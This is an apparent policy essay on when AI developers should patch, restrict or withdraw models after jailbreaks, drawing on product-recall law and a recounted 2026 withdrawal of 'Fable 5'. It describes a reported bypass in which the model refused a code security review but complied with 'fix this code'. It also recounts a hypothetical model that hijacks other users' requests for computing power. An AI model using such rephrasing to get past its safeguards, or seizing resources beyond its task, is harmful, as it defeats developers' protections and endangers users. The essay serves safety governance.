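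Partial coverage protects ordinary users better than it stops attackers. A sycophancy fix that reaches 90% of traffic improves roughly 90% of conversations, but attackers can get around a jailbreak fix with the same coverage by moving to the remaining 10%. The exposure window for a jailbreak therefore lasts until the developer has fixed or closed every route to the model.

The simplest check is to try the reported jailbreak on every app, programming interface, cloud service and pinned version. In their independent comparisons, FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis tested hosted models through the developers' own interfaces, so their results don't show whether copies on other companies' services had the same protection.

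### What should reopen the case?

Before releasing a fix, the developer should write down which results would make it reopen the case. Otherwise it may treat each new failure as a separate problem, much as Waymo counted only incidents with one cause in its school bus recall. One simple rule uses 300 varied attempts a day on each route to the model.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 300 attempts | Chance of at least three |
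|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 95% | 58% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable, reopening the case after a single failure would cause a false alarm about every four days. The developer could instead investigate every failure and reopen the case after three in a day. If the failure rate were 1%, this rule would usually reopen the case in a day or two. These figures again assume independent attempts. Daily tests of known attacks won't discover a new one, so a single confirmed report of a new universal jailbreak should also reopen the case.

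The developer also needs to monitor real use, which can conflict with privacy. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores monitoring data in the cloud under the customer's control. Until that system is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. For these customers, Anthropic presumably can't search old conversations for signs that someone got past a filter, so it depends more on checks made while the model is running.

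### Should testing delay the fix?

Outside testing can take more than a month, as it did when four private organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch. In the earlier example of a jailbreak with two misuses a day, delaying a fix that stops 80% of them for 30 days of testing would allow 48 misuses that the fix could have prevented. The developer should test such a fix internally for a few hours, mainly to check that it works and doesn't block something essential, then release it and let outsiders attack it while it is in use.

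The first outside results could come quickly if access is arranged beforehand, because the UK institute often found serious weaknesses within hours. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an ongoing partnership in which both bodies could test its systems at various stages of development. After the Fable 5 dispute, the company also promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. The UK institute has released a tool that can save some time by stopping each test once its estimate is precise enough and spending the remaining effort where the results are still uncertain.

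If the developer has already paused the model or switched off the dangerous feature, outsiders should test the fix before the developer restores access. Waiting for the test deprives honest users of the service, but it doesn't give attackers more time to use the jailbreak.

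## When is a partial fix enough, and when should the model be withdrawn?

A partial fix is enough if the harm the model still causes is smaller than the harm of withdrawing it. A developer that can't yet show how well its fix works should assume it works badly, which will often mean restricting or pausing the model until the tests are done. A longer withdrawal makes sense only for dangers that no narrower measure can contain.

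### Repair, replacement or refund

Recall law offers three remedies, each with a rough equivalent in AI. The developer can repair the model, replace it with a fallback model, or withdraw it and refund its customers.

US law lets different parties choose the remedy for defective cars and for defective household goods. Under the vehicle title of the U.S. Code, the carmaker chooses, but if a repair fails or takes too long, the owner is entitled to a replacement or refund. Any interested person can ask for a hearing on whether the carmaker has met its duty, and the government can then order specific steps.

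For household goods, the U.S. Code lets the CPSC order whichever remedy it considers in the public interest. Until Congress changed the law in 2008, the company that received the order could choose among the remedies listed in the law. If the company's plan for carrying out the remedy proves ineffective, the CPSC can order changes to it. If the company substantially fails to carry out the plan, the CPSC can revoke its approval, and the company must then stop distributing the product.

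Letting the manufacturer choose the remedy is reasonable for cars because a repaired car normally does everything it did before, but an AI safeguard often takes something useful away. When the CPSC reviews a plan, it has to consider whether the repair changes the product's intended function. For AI, it would be sensible to let the developer choose the first measure, since it can act fastest, and let a regulator choose the next one if the first fails.

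### A rule for withdrawal

A developer should withdraw a model when

*R* > *B* + *S*

Here *R* is the harm per day that remains with the fix in place. It equals the harm per day without a fix, multiplied by the share that the fix doesn't stop.

*B* is the benefit that honest users lose per day by moving to the fallback model. This loss can be large. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of Firefox. Earlier work with the weaker Opus 4.6 had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the difference in counts probably overstates the difference between the models.

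*S* is the harm per day from people switching to less safe models, including attackers who carry on elsewhere. If a rival's model can do everything the attackers wanted, *S* is nearly as large as *R*, so withdrawal achieves little.

Suppose a jailbreak causes $2 million of damage a day. Moving everyone to a fallback model would cost honest users $500,000 a day, and people switching to less safe models would cause another $100,000 of harm a day. The developer should therefore withdraw the model if its fix would still allow more than $600,000 of damage a day.

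In the first version of the example, outside testers have attacked the developer's filter for several days and find that it stops 90% of the damage. The remaining harm is $200,000 a day, so the model should stay available.

In the second version, the developer has the same filter but has tested it only on the reported prompt. It thinks the filter is equally likely to stop 90% of the damage or, if attackers soon get around it, only 10%. The expected harm is $1 million a day, halfway between $200,000 and $1.8 million. The developer should pause the model while it tests the filter, unless a narrower restriction would do better. If testing takes three days, the pause costs $1.8 million, compared with $3 million of expected damage if the model stays up.

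The developer would have to be at least 75% sure that the filter was the good kind to justify keeping the model available without further tests. The first repairs of the Chevrolet Bolt and Waymo's taxis failed, which is a reason to doubt such confidence, though these cases are not a random sample. Assuming that the filter's effectiveness is low until it is tested also gives the developer a reason to test quickly. If the developer could assume 90% effectiveness without evidence, tests could only weaken its case for keeping the model available.

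The developer should make the same comparison for narrower measures before it withdraws the whole model. The table adds one such measure to the example, a filter assumed for simplicity to block no harmless requests.

| Measure | Harm that remains | Benefit lost | Harm from switching | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified filter | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Withdrawal | $0 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
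| One feature switched off | $150,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Verified filter | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |

Withdrawing the model is better than relying on an unverified filter, but switching off one feature is better still. In practice, any estimates of the harms and benefits would be guesses, and the people who benefit from a model are often not the people it harms. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't have to compare costs and benefits before it orders a recall, perhaps because the comparison could take so long. A developer with a few hours to decide needs only a rough estimate, unless the harms and benefits are close.

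### The case for withdrawing first

The argument for withdrawal is strongest when the worst outcome is catastrophic. Suppose a different jailbreak has a 0.1% chance each day of enabling an attack that costs $10 billion. The expected harm is $10 million a day, so even a verified filter that stops 90% of it leaves $1 million a day, which is more than the cost of withdrawal. The argument is stronger if the attack would kill people, because deaths, unlike a withdrawal, are irreversible.

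Not knowing the cause of a problem is another reason to withdraw a model, because a narrow restriction may miss the fault. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power for a task. An automatic limit cuts off most customers but leaves essential ones connected, and about 15% of the answers they get are still unrelated to their questions. The limit reduces the number of people exposed but doesn't correct the model's behavior, and the security team then shuts the model down completely.

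Withdrawal also becomes more attractive if nobody has verified a fix, which makes *R* large, and a decent fallback is already running, which makes *B* small. Both conditions can change within days, so a developer that withdraws a model for these reasons should expect to bring it back soon.

### The case against

Withdrawing a model can hurt the people who use it to protect others. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tested Mythos on live code in critical systems and found that it could combine several minor flaws and write code to check whether an attacker could exploit them. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that cutting off foreign defenders also endangers Americans, because attackers can enter US systems through a weaker partner abroad.

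Some users lose more than others when a model is withdrawn. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts had been telling operators of industrial systems that they didn't need Mythos. A developer should therefore estimate the lost benefit separately for each large group of users, since it may be best to keep the model available to some of them.

Attackers may also lose little when a model is withdrawn. Security leaders who signed an open letter about Fable 5 argued that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got it to do. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that one of them, Alex Stamos, said Chinese open models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws and called shutting down the best American tools "absolutely foolish". O'Brien and colleagues add that a cautious company may lose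 customers to a careless one. This would make the market less safe and give the cautious company a reason to hesitate next time.

Frequent withdrawals could also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks, as some feared after Amazon's warning. They could drive away foreign customers too. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey worries that buyers will turn from American companies to Chinese ones. According to Nolan, the French politician Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

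Most of these harms grow the longer the model is unavailable. A two-day pause delays some bug fixes, while a two-month withdrawal makes customers rebuild their products around another model. But customers may lose trust after the first withdrawal, even if it is short. Clear rules on when a developer can withdraw a model and how it will restore access would limit that loss.

### Both cases applied to Fable 5

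On 12 June 2026, several of the conditions for withdrawal applied to Fable 5. Anthropic had no fix for the bypass, the two sides disagreed about how serious it was, and Opus 4.8 was available as a fallback. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had known someone could jailbreak the model and had released it anyway.

Anthropic could answer that every developer knows this about every model. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a good objection to a general rule of withdrawing models over such jailbreaks, but it doesn't address officials' belief that this jailbreak was not narrow.

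Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the results into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris argues that defenders need this ability.

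Officials could reply that a request which reveals simple flaws might also reveal difficult ones. Anthropic itself wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, and to block the search for flaws that they can't. It therefore mattered whether "fix this code" worked on problems that rival models had failed to solve. Known and planted flaws were a poor test of that, because most were probably easy. Anthropic later reported that the technique gave no access to abilities unique to Mythos.

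A pause of a few days was defensible, because on that Friday no independent body had published an answer to this question and users had a fallback. The pause became harder to defend as test results on rival models came in, and 19 days was probably too long. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 was harder to justify from the start. Its users were vetted defenders, so withdrawing it lost a large benefit, and the risk to it from a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was small.

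### Which restriction suits which danger?

| Restriction | Danger it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verified users only | Skills that a few professionals need and many criminals want, such as penetration testing | Attackers can steal or rent a verified account |
| One feature off | Harm that depends on a particular tool, such as running code or browsing the web | Dangerous and ordinary uses may look the same |
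| Slower access | Harm that depends on volume, such as propaganda or automated scanning for flaws | One answer may be enough, and attackers can open more accounts |
| Rollback | A fault that a recent update introduced | Earlier versions may share the fault |

Restricting a model to verified users preserves much of its benefit, but the developer needs a way to verify them beforehand. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in June, so an order about foreigners' access led it to withdraw the model for everyone. Verification can also fail against capable attackers. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping its trusted customers connected during a wave of attacks. It decides against this because the attackers' AI model is good enough at hacking to take over those customers' accounts.

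Switching off a feature works best when the feature has a clear boundary. A developer can reliably stop a model from browsing the web by disconnecting the browser. It can't as easily switch off "cybersecurity", because fixing code is also part of ordinary programming. To be sure of blocking Amazon's technique in June without a new classifier, Anthropic might have had to stop Fable 5 from repairing code at all. That would have hurt programmers a great deal, though less than losing the whole model.

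The value of slower access depends on how many requests an attack needs. If an attack takes 10,000 prompts, cutting the limit from 1,000 prompts an hour to ten lengthens the attack from ten hours to about six weeks. But an attacker with 100 accounts could still finish in ten hours, so the limit has to apply to each person, not just each account.

A rollback is usually the best choice when a fault appears right after an update, as with GPT-4o. If the developer doesn't know when the fault arose, it should test the older version before restoring it. The company in the scenario about hijacked requests leaves its earlier models switched off until it knows whether they have the same fault.

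If a jailbreak has given more people access to a model's hacking skills, CNAS wants the government to help strengthen the systems they are likely to attack. This takes longer than adding a filter to the model, but it also protects against attacks that use rival models.

### Open weights

Withdrawing an open model stops only new downloads from the developer's own page, so timing matters a great deal. If people download a model at a steady rate and nobody else republishes it, removing the files after a week prevents about 81% of the copies that would otherwise exist a month after the removal. Removing them after a year prevents about 8%. Even then, removal does little harm to honest users when a safer version exists, since they can download that one instead.

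Cloud companies have more control over what happens next. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale use of AI models, including open ones, runs on cloud companies' computers. These companies could help trace a harmful service to the customer running it and shut the service down. A developer could send them a way to recognise the dangerous model, much as security firms share descriptions of computer viruses.

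This would work better against a propaganda network that needs thousands of chips than against one person who wants instructions for a weapon. Someone could also alter the model to avoid recognition or rent computers from a company that doesn't check. Nobody can reverse the release, so the developer has to apply the withdrawal rule before it publishes the weights, assuming that attackers will remove the safeguards.

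### Users who love the model

Some users of GPT-4o believed they were in a relationship with it, and losing such a model can cause distress. The developer should count that distress as a harm of withdrawal, even if the relationship was bad for the user. But much of it comes at the time of withdrawal, while the harm from keeping the model continues every day. Suppose the distress equals 40 days of harm from the model. Over the first week, withdrawal does more harm than keeping the model, but over a year it prevents about nine times as much harm as it causes.

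If the danger builds up slowly, the developer can withdraw the model more gently. It can first close the model to new users so that they don't become attached to it, then announce a final date and offer human support before then. But if the model is encouraging people to hurt themselves, the developer should restrict those conversations at once, even if it keeps the model available for other uses for a while.

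### Models in essential services

A hospital that depends on a model needs a fallback before anything goes wrong, and it may not know everywhere it uses the model. After the June withdrawal, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A company that records these settings from the day it adopts a model can switch to a fallback much sooner.

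According to Just Security, a US presidential memorandum from June 2026 tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A week later, the government's order led Anthropic to cut off allied governments that were using its models.

It makes sense to require developers to tell the government before they restrict a model, because a sudden shutdown during a military operation could kill people. Requiring the government's approval is riskier, because if the fault is in the model itself, the users with the most important tasks are the ones who most need to stop using it. A better rule would let the developer restrict the model after warning the government, and would require both to keep a tested alternative ready. O'Brien and colleagues note that for some decisions, such as whether to launch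 a nuclear weapon, limiting the use of AI may be safer than relying on a fallback.

### Who should decide?

Neither the developer nor the government should have sole control over both withdrawing a model and returning it to service. The developer knows the model best but loses money by withdrawing it. The government doesn't have that conflict of interest but may have others. Swire believes that the administration used export controls on foreigners because it wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone, and the order came during a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

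Many people at a developer should be able to pause a model. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can trigger a stop by pulling a cord, and Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. A developer could let any senior member of its safety or security staff pause a model for a few hours, after which a named executive would have to extend or end the pause.

Restarting a model should require more agreement than withdrawing it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, three drug companies paused trials after participants fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board can stop a trial in such cases. The board then investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its advice. Getting this agreement can be slow. O'Brien and colleagues report that AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. An AI developer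 with users worldwide would do better with one lead reviewer whose tests other governments agree to accept.

### Committing in advance

Developers' published promises leave most of these decisions open. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, makes clear that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, which permits a pause but doesn't commit the company to one. In the May 2025 version, since replaced, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't yet put a required safeguard in place, but it's hard to say what would have broken that promise.

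A written trigger should name something staff can observe and the action that follows. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, if there is clear evidence that someone is using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the company calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation. The trigger would be stronger if the restriction came before the meeting, which might take days to arrange.

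The developer should also rehearse the shutdown. It could send a small share of each willing customer's requests to the fallback model for an hour every few months. Some applications would break, and their owners could repair them before a real emergency. The developer could also use the results to estimate the benefit lost instead of guessing.

Contracts can remove some of the pressure to keep a dangerous model running. Many promise customers that a service will be available for a minimum share of the time. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies, so that a developer doesn't restore a model early to avoid a penalty. They also suggest that developers could pool the cost of withdrawals, as shipowners pool large losses through mutual insurance clubs. The pool would need strict rules to keep careful companies from paying for the mistakes of careless ones.

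The developer should set the conditions for a model's return before it needs them, including which tests the model must pass, who runs them and who approves the decision. It could then restore access in stages, starting with verified users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. If no reliable fix exists, they think the developer should retire the model.

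A withdrawal also needs an expiry date, so that it doesn't continue just because nobody has reviewed it. When a court halts distribution of a household product while the Consumer Product Safety Commission completes its case, the order lasts at most 30 days unless the court extends it. For a hosted model, seven days would be a better limit, because testers can often find serious weaknesses within hours. At the end of each week, whoever ordered the withdrawal would have to publish a reason for extending it or let the model return.
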